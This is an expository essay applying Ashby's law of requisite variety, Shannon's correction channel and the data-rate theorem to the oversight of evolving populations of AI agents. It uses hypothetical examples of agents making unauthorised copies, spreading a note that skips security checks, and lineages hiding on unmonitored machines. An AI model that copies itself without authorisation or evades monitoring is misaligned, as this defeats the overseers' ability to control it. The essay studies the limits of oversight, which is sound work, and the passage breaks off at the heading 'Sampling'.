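# Requisite variety and the limits on overseeing evolving populations of AI systems

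## What does it mean to oversee an evolving population of AI components?

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed the concept of requisite variety in the 1950s as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Put loosely, a controller with too few different responses cannot keep outcomes steady against many different disturbances. Some writers on AI safety now ask whether limits of this kind prevent anyone from keeping a large and changing collection of AI systems safe indefinitely. Answering that question first requires defining what it takes to control something, what a "population" of AI is, and when such a population evolves instead of merely changing.

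### The control loop

A controller is anything that senses a system's state, chooses a response and acts to keep outcomes within a desired range. One of the simplest examples in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a thermostat that keeps a water-bath between 36° and 37°C. A disturbance is any event that would push the temperature out of that range if the thermostat did nothing, such as a cold draught, a cold object dropped in or a jug of cold water. The temperature is the essential variable, Ashby's name for one of the few quantities that must stay within limits whatever else changes. The thermostat doesn't need to stop the water from sloshing about or turning cloudy.

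The thermostat works in a loop of four steps. It senses that the water is at 35.8°C. It has a model, in the thin sense that its design relies on the heater warming the water. It evaluates the reading and finds that it is below 36°C. It acts by switching on the heater. The next reading reflects whatever has happened since, including the heater's effect, and the loop starts again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts only three functions (sensing, decision-making and intervention), but adds that good decisions need a good model of the thing being manipulated. It helps to treat the model as a separate step, because a controller can read a situation correctly and still be wrong about what its response will do.

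A good thermostat keeps a bath's temperature record nearly flat, and Ashby points out that nobody can tell from such a record what draughts and cold objects the bath had been exposed to that day. Good control stops disturbances from showing up in the essential variable, which here is temperature. But a flat record may also mean that little disturbed the bath, which makes it hard to judge a controller from outside. Ashby's imagined buyer addresses this by testing two baths against similar disturbances.

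An overseer is the controller, human, automated or mixed, of a population of AI components. One example is a person in charge of forty AI agents that write software for a company. The agents are programs built on AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The essential variables might be whether customer data stay inside the company, whether agents run only on authorised machines, and whether spending stays under a cap. The overseer senses what the agents are doing through logs, alerts and requests for approval. Their model is what they believe an agent will do next, or what they believe will happen if they pause it halfway through changing a database. They evaluate by comparing what they see with the limits, and they act by approving, pausing, rewriting instructions, revoking a password or restoring a backup.

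Every step is harder here than it was for the thermostat. What the operator can sense depends on their position in the process. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one low-level command, and each position (approving, monitoring, inspecting the finished work) has its own delay and workload. The essential variables also have no ready-made sensor. "Our agents must not discriminate against job applicants" states a legal condition, but according to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), such a condition becomes an essential variable only once someone makes it measurable, senses it through a channel, connects it to a decision rule and ties it to an intervention.

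### Variety, channels and bandwidth

Variety is the number of distinguishable states, disturbances or responses. It can also be expressed in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number. A yes-or-no answer has a variety of 1 bit, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. The logarithm is convenient because the varieties of independent sources can then be added. In Ashby's example, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) but cannot sex them, while his wife can sex them (1 bit) but knows nothing of breeds. Together they can distinguish sixteen classes (4 bits). Requisite variety is the minimum variety of responses needed to keep outcomes within the desired range.

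The word "distinguishable" in that definition makes variety depend on the observer as well as on the thing observed. A semaphore signaller with two arms, each with eight possible positions, can form 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart sees only 36. Suppose each of the forty agents is either working, waiting, stuck or misbehaving. If the agents vary independently, the fleet has 80 bits of variety, 2 for each agent. A dashboard that shows only how many agents are misbehaving has 41 possible readings, or about 5.4 bits, and an operator who relies on it will not know which agent to stop.

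Independent failure is a large assumption for AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) observes that instances from one lineage share weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) and infrastructure, so a failure in what they share can hit them all at once. If forty agents always fail together, an overseer has far fewer cases to tell apart, but each failure is much worse because it affects all forty.

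A channel is anything that carries information from one place to another, such as a wire, a log file or a weekly meeting. How much information it carries depends on what other messages it could have carried. In another of Ashby's examples, two soldiers' wives each receive the message "I am well". One husband's captors let prisoners choose between that and two grades of illness, while the other's captors permit no other message. Only the first wife learns anything about her husband's health. Similarly, a log that records "task completed" whatever an agent did gives its reader no information about the agent's actions. Errors also remove more information than one might guess. A channel that carries equally likely 0s and 1s and gets one in a hundred wrong loses about 8 per cent of the information, because the receiver does not know which ones are wrong.

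Bandwidth is the rate at which a controller can receive, process and act on information, in bits per unit of time. Chin and colleagues imagine a thermostat that can take a room's temperature only once a year. Even with an excellent thermometer and a powerful heater, it will fail to keep the room comfortable. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that when the channel is the bottleneck, neither a better control rule nor a stronger heater would have prevented the failure. Human reviewers face a milder version of the same problem. If forty agents each take an action every ten seconds, they take 14,400 an hour, and a reviewer who needs a minute per action can check only one in 240.

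### From many copies to an evolving population

An AI component is any part of an AI population that can vary: a model, an agent, a stored memory, a piece of code or a hardware unit. Companies run many copies of the same model, along with fine-tuned copies that have had extra training for a particular job. Agents write notes and read them later. They share libraries of code, and when one agent edits a library, the others run the edited version. Technicians replace failed chips, perhaps with a different type of chip that fails less often. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that may copy itself to work on a large task in parallel. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes, and can revise them.

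The same machines can hold several populations at once, so anyone who speaks of an AI population has to specify what counts as an individual. For example, a useful set of instructions may spread through a thousand agents whose weights never change. In that case, overseers need to track the instructions.

An evolving population is one whose variants are retained or copied at different rates because of their effects. That takes three conditions:

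- *Variation.* The components differ from one another.
- *Retention.* The differences last, or pass to copies.
- *Differential copying.* Some variants survive longer or leave more copies than others because of what they do.

A population can meet the first condition without evolving. If the forty agents start from one file each morning and are deleted each night, they will behave differently from one another during the day, because language models choose their words partly at random, but nothing will carry over. If they keep their notes, the differences last. The notes may drift, but as long as every agent leaves exactly one successor, none gains on the others. That changes if a scheduler makes more copies of whichever agents finish fastest. If a note that reads "skip the slow security check" saves time, it will then spread, even if no person or agent wanted it to.

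This can change the risk from a population even if every component in it behaves exactly as before. Cadotte proves that this can happen with rates of unauthorised copying. In a made-up example, 99 per cent of agents break a rule once in 1,000 tasks, while the other 1 per cent break it once in 100 tasks and leave twice as many copies per round. After seven rounds the worse variant makes up 56 per cent of the population, and the rate of violations has risen from about one in 900 tasks to about one in 165. A test of any single agent would give the same result before and after.

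Whether present AI systems meet the conditions for evolution seems to depend on the system. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that selection is routine in machine learning but heritable variation does not arise there naturally, because many models are single, monolithic objects and training a group of them toward one goal makes them more alike. That seems right for a model that a company trains once and then freezes, but less so for agents that keep and rewrite their own memories. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point to a system that refines its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run, and they want regulators to ask of any deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their checklist covers copying, heritable differences, sources of variation, selection pressures and access to an outside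 environment such as cloud computers. Meeting every item would not establish that a deployed population is evolving autonomously. For that, Cadotte requires evidence that inherited differences actually affect which lineages leave descendants, and considers it uncertain when this will happen.

It also matters who does the selecting. *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, compares breeder scenarios to domestication and says current development methods belong in this category. Both kinds of scenario meet the three conditions, but in breeder scenarios the overseer already has some control over copying.

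### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, although many people use the words interchangeably. Control is operational and acts beforehand or in real time, through measures such as a programmed spending limit, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or a person who must approve each payment. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or reviews what has already happened, as audits, incident reports and appeals do. Control aims to prevent a failure, while oversight more often finds failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. The paper also counts red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, as oversight, so the distinction is not purely one of timing. Finding a weakness prevents nothing until somebody acts on it, so oversight that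 is meant to prevent harm always needs some control as well.

Later review is useful when harm can be undone, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent transfer the next day and can sometimes reverse it, but much less useful when an agent has published a secret. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for intervention in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step. But people can't intervene in real time if an agent acts too quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the difficulty of monitoring agents that work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another, and says kill-switches and rollbacks may not always work on them. Engineers have long handled fast machines by fixing their limits in advance, so no person has to supervise each pulse of a car's fuel injector. Manheim and Homewood argue that this works when the designers know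 the system and can define every relevant scenario. That condition is hard to meet for a general-purpose agent in an open environment, and harder if the agent's successors differ from it.

An overseer of an AI population, in the wide sense defined earlier, does both jobs. The division between them depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system. A quality inspector at the end of a production line can be seen as a reviewer of the line or as a working part of a larger system. Either way, the inspector has to be able to recognise a bad product.

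### Who raised the question

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described control in 1948 as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system toward a goal. Ashby made this idea quantitative in 1956, claiming that the information a channel can carry limits the regulation anyone can achieve through it. The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen applied limits of this kind to AI. Their thesis, substrate-needs convergence, is that selection drives self-sustaining AI toward conditions that suit its hardware and kill humans, and that no overseer can prevent this forever. In the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen credits Landry with all of the technical argument. In 2026, Chin and colleagues complained that writers on "loss of control" seldom define control, and defined it themselves as the ability to set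 plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Müller and colleagues, also writing in 2026, start from evolutionary biology and recommend, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that human control over the reproduction of AI be "absolute and complete".

### All effects, harmful effects, and time

Whether anyone could satisfy a demand that strong is really three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

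An overseer almost certainly cannot control all the effects of an AI population, but no controller controls every effect of the system it regulates. A thermostat in a water bath, for example, regulates the temperature and almost nothing else. A proof that some effects will always escape control would therefore apply to every successful controller too.

Ashby defines survival as staying out of a certain set of states. A mouse that escapes a cat has survived even if its posture or temperature has changed or it has lost an ear, because it has avoided states such as being in four pieces. Likewise, an overseer trying to control harmful effects can leave most effects alone, provided it can tell which ones lead to fatal states while there is still time to act. Identifying those effects in time is most of the difficulty, since they may be among the ones nobody is watching.

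How long control is likely to last depends on how its chance of failure changes over time. If control has a constant 1 per cent chance of failing fatally each year, the total chance of failure reaches one half after 69 years and then approaches certainty. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent but halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. An argument that control must eventually fail therefore has to show that the yearly chance of failure does not shrink fast enough to keep the total below certainty, not just that overseers are fallible.

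## What does Ashby's law say?

According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, an overseer with too few different responses can lose control even if they see every disturbance immediately and never make a mistake. This limit would remain even if somebody fixed ordinary problems such as fatigue, broken sensors and late alerts. Ashby derived it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* from a two-player game with no machines in it.

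### The table game

Ashby calls the players D, for disturbance, and R, for regulator, his word for a controller. D picks a row of a table. R sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R is trying to get an *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. With this table, R could also force *b* every time, or *c*. Ashby calls this complete control of the outcome.

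To find a rule for larger tables, Ashby first excludes those where a letter appears twice in the same column. Such a table makes the game too easy, because R could give the same response to two different disturbances and get the same outcome. In the remaining tables, a player who never changes response gets a different outcome for every disturbance. One of Ashby's examples has nine rows and three columns. How few different outcomes can R produce across the nine disturbances?

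Take any one outcome, say *k*. Each column contains it at most once, so R can produce *k* against at most three disturbances, using a different response each time. If each outcome can take care of at most three disturbances, nine disturbances need at least three outcomes. The same reasoning works for a table of any size:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

R can't always reach this minimum. In Ashby's nine-row table, R can get *k* against the first three disturbances, but every response to the fourth gives *b*, which appears nowhere else. The fewest outcomes R can achieve in this table is five.

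The controller does reach the minimum in the case of a dial numbered from 0 to 63. A disturbance sets the dial to one of the 64 numbers, all equally likely. The controller may then turn it back by 0 to 7 steps, which gives it 8 possible responses. If it always turns back to a multiple of 8, the dial ends at 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56. This leaves 8 outcomes, and no policy could leave fewer because 64 ÷ 8 = 8.

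In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. The disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the responses have 3, so at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits remain in the outcome. In Ashby's phrase, "variety can destroy variety". Each doubling of the number of responses can remove one more bit, and holding the dial at a single number would require all 64 responses.

### The entropy form

Ashby also proved a version that accounts for how often each disturbance happens. It uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty on which Claude Shannon built information theory in 1948. The entropy of a source is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible output. Sixty-four equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 6 bits. If one of them happens half the time and the other 63 share the remaining half equally, the entropy falls to about 4 bits, because the disturbances are easier to predict.

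The bound is:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

- H(E) is the entropy of the essential variable, which is the outcome in the table game.
- H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances.
- H(R) is the entropy of the responses, or how varied the controller's behaviour is overall.
- H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once we know the disturbance. It is zero if the controller always meets the same disturbance with the same response.

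The proof starts by writing the joint entropy of disturbance and response in two ways, which gives H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). The rule against repeated letters becomes the assumption that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Substituting gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R). Knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average, so H(E|R) ≤ H(E), and rearranging gives the bound.

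*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that the difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, which is the number of bits the response carries about the disturbance. A controller who turns the dial back by a random 0 to 7 steps uses all eight responses, so H(R) is 3 bits. But H(R|D) is also 3 bits, so the difference is zero and the dial ends up at least as unpredictable as before. If a controller can see only whether the number is odd or even, their responses can carry at most 1 bit about the disturbance, so at least 5 bits remain in the outcome however far they can turn the dial.

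Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits the cyberneticist Arvid Aulin with adding H(R|D) to the law, although the term already appears in Ashby's 1956 derivation. The entry concludes from the term that a controller with many responses must also know which one to choose, and that a blind guess is less likely to work as the number of disturbances and responses grows.

Because entropy is an average, this version of the law can make rare disasters look negligible. A disturbance with a one-in-a-million chance adds only about 0.00002 bits to H(D), even if it would kill everyone. An overseer worried about catastrophes should also use the counting version, in which a rare disturbance counts as much as a common one.

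### Shannon's correction channel

Shannon had proved a very similar result about communication lines, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem* reproduces. Suppose noise corrupts some of the digits on a line, and an observer who sees both what went in and what came out sends corrections along a second line. The second line can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if its capacity equals the information that the noise destroyed, but not if its capacity is smaller. For example, a line that carries 1,000 equally likely binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong needs about 81 bits of corrections a second.

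In 1956, Ashby compared controlling a system to correcting noise in a message, and he developed the comparison in a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications*. The noise corresponds to the disturbance, and the line that carries corrections corresponds to the controller. The message corresponds to a constant, because a controller tries to produce the same outcome every time. A controller therefore can't reduce the variety of outcomes by more than the amount of information its responses carry about the disturbance.

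Ashby's law seems to match only the half of Shannon's theorem that says a large enough correction line is necessary, although *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) describes the law as a restatement of the theorem, and Klaus Krippendorff's entry *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* in the Principia Cybernetica Web dictionary calls the two isomorphic. Shannon also showed that a large enough line is sufficient, given a suitable code. Under Ashby's law, a controller with enough responses can still fail, because the table may contain no good response to some disturbance.

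### What the law assumes

Several of the assumptions favour the controller, R, which sees D's move before choosing, has no deadline and never makes a mistake. A controller without these advantages can't beat the bound either.

Other assumptions concern how to fill in the table. R makes one move at a time, so each combination of actions must count as a separate response. An operator who can pause an agent, revoke its password, do both or do neither has four responses. The table must include only disturbances that can really happen. Each cell holds one definite outcome, and the table doesn't change during the game. Ashby describes it as "the hard external world", which a controller has to take for granted.

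The rule against repeated letters is more troublesome, because real situations often break it. Ashby gives an example himself, a puzzle about a butler who doesn't know which guest is coming to dinner. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B. With three disturbances (the guests) and two responses (the drinks), the counting bound would require at least two outcomes, but the butler can achieve just one, in which every guest is satisfied. The bound doesn't apply because one response, sherry, gives the same outcome for two disturbances.

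According to *What is a Systems Approach?*, the success of real applications of the law depends on how disturbances are counted. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) counts two states of the environment as different only if they require different responses. Mr. A and Mr. C would then be a single state, at least in this cellar. Before the law yields a number, somebody has to work out which disturbances need different responses, and the total number of states an AI population could be in can't substitute for this work.

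### When the environment absorbs disturbances

Ashby extended the law to tables with repeats. Suppose each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column. One response can then produce the same outcome against *k* disturbances, and the bound becomes:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ (*k* × number of responses)

With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, the minimum falls from 8 outcomes to 2 if *k* is 4. If *k* is 8 it falls to 1, and the bound no longer rules out perfect control. In bits, the correction subtracts log₂ *k* from the minimum. The entropy form subtracts a similar quantity, K, for the variety that the environment absorbs without any help from the controller:

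H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

A tortoise's shell absorbs variety in this way, by turning a great many different bites and blows into much the same non-event. Ashby also gives a small table, with five disturbances and four responses, in which repeats make R's task easier. Sorted by outcome, R's options against each disturbance are:

| Disturbance | Responses that give *a* | Responses that give *b* | Responses that give *d* |
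|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | γ or δ | α | β |
| **2** | α or γ | none | β or δ |
| **3** | β, γ or δ | none | α |
| **4** | γ | β or δ | α |
| **5** | β | γ | α or δ |

R can get *a* against all five disturbances with only two responses, γ for the first four and β for the fifth.

People often omit K and say that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn reject this stronger version as a general rule. Their example is a bacterium, which copes with many kinds of food and poison although it can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements. Yet *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* presents the stronger version as a theorem for designers of AI agents, without the condition about distinct outcomes. Anyone who draws a conclusion about AI oversight from that version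 skips the step that needs the most evidence, which is showing that the condition holds.

### Is the law a tautology?

Ashby acknowledged that the law "owes nothing to experiment", any more than does the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Dewhurst (1991) made this an objection in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling the law a "limited tautology". He argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may miss options when they design controllers. He allowed that requisite variety offers one strategy among others, which may suit certain situations.

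Even if the law is a tautology, it can rule out designs. Ashby imagines a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness, so that each needs its own camera setting. A camera with only twelve settings can't bring all twenty negatives to the same sharpness and density, and we can know this without building the camera. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law "a very simple theorem" with "truly profound consequences".

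Dewhurst's objection has more force against the way people apply the theorem. Although the arithmetic can't be false, a claim that some overseer lacks requisite variety can easily be wrong, because it also depends on a description of the table of disturbances and outcomes. Ashby himself sometimes applied the theorem rather hastily. He asked how far Hitler controlled Germany and answered that Hitler's control as a regulator came to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He gave no table to support this, though he added that the future would have to test it.

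Another danger is overlooking options. An engineer who thinks a water bath's thermostat needs a separate response for every draught will look for a more elaborate thermostat, when insulating the bath might be enough.

### Reaching a goal without full control

The cognitive engineer John Flach explains in *Requisite Variety* (2016) that a controller without the requisite variety for full control can't reach some states of the process, but may still achieve particular goals or avoid catastrophe. In Ashby's five-row table, for example, R can always get *a*, can't get *b* if D picks the second or third row, and can never get *c*. R's control is far from complete, but that only matters if the goal is *b* or *c*.

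Suppose that at any moment either all forty AI agents from the earlier example are behaving or exactly one is misbehaving, which makes 41 cases. An operator who wants to stop only the misbehaving agent needs 41 different responses, including doing nothing. If the console has a single button that pauses the whole fleet, the operator can't do this. They can still protect customer data by pressing the button whenever an agent misbehaves, provided the pause comes in time to prevent a leak, but this also stops the thirty-nine well-behaved agents.

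Flach adds that having enough variety doesn't guarantee control, because the controller's freedom must also have a structure that fits the process. This requires a valid model of the process, conscious or not. Suppose any final reading from 0 to 7 on the dial is acceptable, and two controllers each have eight responses, enough to reduce the outcomes to eight. The first can turn the dial back by 0 to 7 steps and will succeed for only 15 of the 64 starting numbers. The second can turn it back by 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56 steps, and will succeed for all 64.

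### What a controller can do and what it will do

Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but the house will still get cold if the owner has set it never to run at full power. A defending army may have plenty of troops and guns but be unable to move them to where the attack comes. Another of their examples is the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

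Chin and colleagues hold that Ashby's law refers to effective variety. That fits the entropy form, where H(R) depends on how often the controller gives each response and an unused response adds nothing. The counting form also works with the responses available to a controller, but then it gives only an upper limit on how well the controller could do. Too little intrinsic variety can therefore prove that a design will fail, but having plenty proves very little about whether it will succeed. High effective variety isn't enough for success either, as the controller who turned the dial at random showed.

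Using less than the full range isn't always a fault. Flach describes how a skilled golfer locks out most of the body's freedom of movement for a given shot, because the unneeded movements would only add noise. Chin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between variety and alignment, by which they mean how far the goals of a system's parts support one another. If a delivery company gives its drivers more discretion, they can cope with more surprises on the road, but they also have more ways to work against the company. Rules that keep the drivers working toward the company's goals usually reduce their effective variety.

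For an overseer of AI agents, the gap between the two kinds of variety can be very large. Suppose a reviewer can approve, edit, reject or escalate each action an agent proposes. Those four options allow up to 2 bits of variety per decision. If the reviewer approves 99 per cent of the actions and divides the rest equally among the other three responses, the entropy of the responses is only about 0.1 bits. That may be enough if 99 per cent of the actions really are fine. But suppose one action in ten needs something other than approval, again divided equally among the three, and a given response has a different result for each of the four kinds of action. The disturbances then have an entropy of about 0.63 bits per decision, so the outcomes must have an entropy of at least 0.53 bits, even though the reviewer has all four responses available.

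## How much information must an overseer receive, and how soon?

A problem that an overseer of an AI population misses may be bigger an hour later, whereas a mistake in Ashby's table game can't get worse because the game ends after one move. The overseer therefore has to take in information at least as fast as problems grow. Around 2000, control theorists including Sekhar Tatikonda, Sanjoy Mitter, Girish Nair and Robin Evans worked out the minimum rate for a simple class of systems, a result known as the data-rate theorem.

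### The data-rate theorem

A system is unstable if small deviations grow when nobody intervenes, as they do for a broom balanced on a fingertip. It is linear if doubling a deviation doubles its effects. In the simplest unstable linear system, a single number *x* measures the deviation from the target, and each step multiplies *x* by a growth factor *a*. At each step, a sensor sends the controller one of *M* possible messages, or log₂ *M* bits.

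Suppose *a* is 1.5 and the controller knows only that *x* lies between −8 and 8. The sensor sends one bit, the sign of *x*. If the sign is positive, *x* lies between 0 and 8, and the controller pushes it down by 4. Now *x* lies between −4 and 4, and growth widens the range to between −6 and 6. After another step the range is −4.5 to 4.5, and it keeps shrinking. If *a* is 3, growth after the same push widens the range to between −12 and 12, so the controller knows less about *x* after each step than it did before.

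Growth multiplies the width of the controller's uncertainty by *a* at each step, and *M* messages can divide it into at most *M* equal parts. The range shrinks only if *M* is greater than *a*. The rate R, in bits per step, must therefore satisfy:

R > log₂ *a*

No scheme can avoid this limit. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof for rates below log₂ *a*. Over *n* steps the controller can receive at most *M*ⁿ different message sequences, so it can choose from at most *M*ⁿ courses of action, while growth multiplies the width of the starting range by *a*ⁿ. With *a* = 3 and one bit per step, ten steps allow 1,024 courses of action, but the range becomes 59,049 times wider. If *x* was equally likely to start anywhere in its range, it has at most a 1.7 per cent chance of ending inside a target as wide as the starting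 range, and that chance falls toward zero with more steps. The proof holds even if the controller knows every future disturbance in advance.

When several deviations grow independently, their requirements add up:

R > the sum of log₂ *a* over all the deviations that grow

Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, explain this in terms of volume. The controller's uncertainty fills a region with one dimension for each growing deviation. Each step multiplies the region's volume by the product of the growth factors, so the messages must shrink it at least as fast. Deviations that die out by themselves need no bits, however many there are. They also constructed a scheme that works at any rate above the sum, and extended the theorem to non-linear systems, using the growth factors near the target.

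Continuing disturbances stop the range from shrinking to nothing. If each step adds a disturbance of up to 1 unit, the range in the first example settles at −4 to 4. A very large disturbance can throw *x* outside the controller's estimated range, so Kostina and colleagues use an occasional message to report whether *x* is still inside it. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and widens the range until it finds *x* again. One bit per step is then enough for any growth factor below 2, even if disturbances have no maximum size. Overseers have reason to do something similar, since they can't learn that their expectations were wrong from reports that cover only the expected kinds of failure.

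### What one bit can buy

The data-rate theorem concerns deviations that grow over many steps. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit that applies to a single step of control in any system. They compare a closed-loop controller, which observes the state before acting, with an open-loop controller, which acts without looking:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

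Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy the closed-loop controller removes from the system, ΔH(open) is the most that any open-loop controller could remove, and I(X;C) is the information the controller has about the state, in bits. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the open-loop maximum.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that is in state 0 or state 1 and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, they remain so when the controller flips without looking. A controller that looks first gains 1 bit of information, which it can use to produce a 0 every time. But a controller that can reset the system to 0 from either state doesn't need to look.

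Restarting the forty agents from one file every day, as in the earlier example, works even if the overseer has no idea how their notes differ, though it also erases the useful notes. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* presents a bound with no term for such blind resets, in which any disturbance entropy beyond the channel's capacity must show up in the outcome. The bound therefore overstates how much information an overseer needs whenever blind resets are available.

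A bit of information can also remove less than one bit of entropy. With the single-button console, for example, the 5.3 bits that identify one misbehaving agent out of forty are useless. Removing entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a fleet that leaks customer data every time is perfectly predictable. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), later work by Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a class of cost functions, which can count some outcomes as worse than others.

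### A thousand lineages

Suppose an overseer is responsible for 1,000 lineages, each made up of an agent and all the copies descended from it. In each lineage, the gap between the number of copies running and the number authorised doubles every hour unless somebody corrects it. If the lineages are independent, the overseer needs at least log₂ 2 = 1 bit an hour about each one, or 1,000 bits an hour in total.

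The overseer needs these bits because it is uncertain about the gaps, and growth matters because it magnifies that uncertainty. An overseer that knew every gap exactly, and knew that each would exactly double, could work out all the corrections on the first day and would need no further information.

One person could probably handle this much information. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second. English text carries only about 1 bit per character, because earlier letters make later ones easier to guess, so the typist's output is roughly 10 bits a second, or 36,000 bits an hour. That is 36 times the 1,000 bits an hour that the thousand lineages require. Judging unfamiliar logs is presumably slower than typing, but a tenth of the typist's rate would be enough. If the gaps doubled every minute, the requirement would rise to 60,000 bits an hour, which is more than one person could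 handle.

This comparison makes oversight look much easier than it is, partly because the theorem assumes that the controller knows the growth factor. Suppose the overseer knows that a lineage has exactly 100 unauthorised copies, but only that the number will grow by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5 in the next hour. An hour later, there could be anywhere from 150 to 250 copies. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives separate limits for cases like this. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits can be enough for control even when the growth factor varies at random and has no upper limit. But random growth is a milder problem than growth that jumps because agents have found a new way to copy themselves.

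The second assumption concerns the encoder, which turns the state into messages. In the version by Nair and colleagues, the encoder has access to the whole state, a full record of its past observations and unlimited computing power. In an AI company, the encoder is a mixture of logging software, dashboards and people who write summaries. To send one useful bit per lineage per hour, it has to measure every lineage and identify which differences matter. The encoder may do most of the work of oversight before the person reads anything. If a lineage runs on a machine that nobody monitors, the encoder receives no data about it, and the person's spare capacity of 35,000 bits an hour does not help to find it.

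The theorem also assumes that the controller can act effectively against every deviation that grows. If the overseer can't shut down the machines a lineage runs on, more information about that lineage won't help the overseer shrink it.

Assuming independence, on the other hand, can make the requirement too high. If all 1,000 gaps always moved together, information about one would be enough for all of them. Kostina and colleagues give a more unusual example in which prior knowledge replaces bandwidth. Suppose the middle third of a range is removed, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. If *x* starts somewhere in what is left and there are no disturbances, one bit per step is enough to control a growth factor of 2.9, because the controller only has to identify which of two pieces *x* is in.

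### Delay

An overseer can receive enough information but receive it too late. Kostina and colleagues prove that a constant delay leaves the minimum information rate unchanged, but each step of delay multiplies the deviation by the growth factor. If copies double every hour and reports arrive six hours late, one unauthorised copy becomes 2⁶ = 64 by the time the overseer learns of it. Deleting only the copy described in the report leaves 63 others running. In the proof, the controller compensates by multiplying its response by the same factor. An overseer would have to predict how many descendants the copy now has and find them all.

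Errors on the channel create a similar problem, because a deviation keeps growing while the controller waits for a reliable message about it. A channel that eventually gets every message right can therefore still be too slow to stabilise a system. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* accounts for this by measuring a noisy channel by its "anytime capacity", which depends on how quickly the chance of a remaining error falls over time.

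If a population starts from one copy, an overseer who can clean up at most *N* copies at once must act within log₂ *N* doubling times. If *N* is 1,000 and the number of copies doubles every hour, the overseer has just under ten hours. Increasing the clean-up capacity tenfold adds only 3.3 hours, whereas lengthening the doubling time to two hours adds about ten.

Kostina and colleagues show that a controller can stabilise a system even if messages get through only some of the time, provided each message carries enough information to make up for the gaps. If deviations double every hour, an overseer who works eight hours in every twenty-four would need more than 3 bits per lineage for each working hour, instead of 1. During the other sixteen hours, any deviation would grow by a factor of 65,536. The system still counts as stable, because the theorem requires only that deviations stay below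 some finite limit on average, and that limit may be too high to tolerate.

### Sampling

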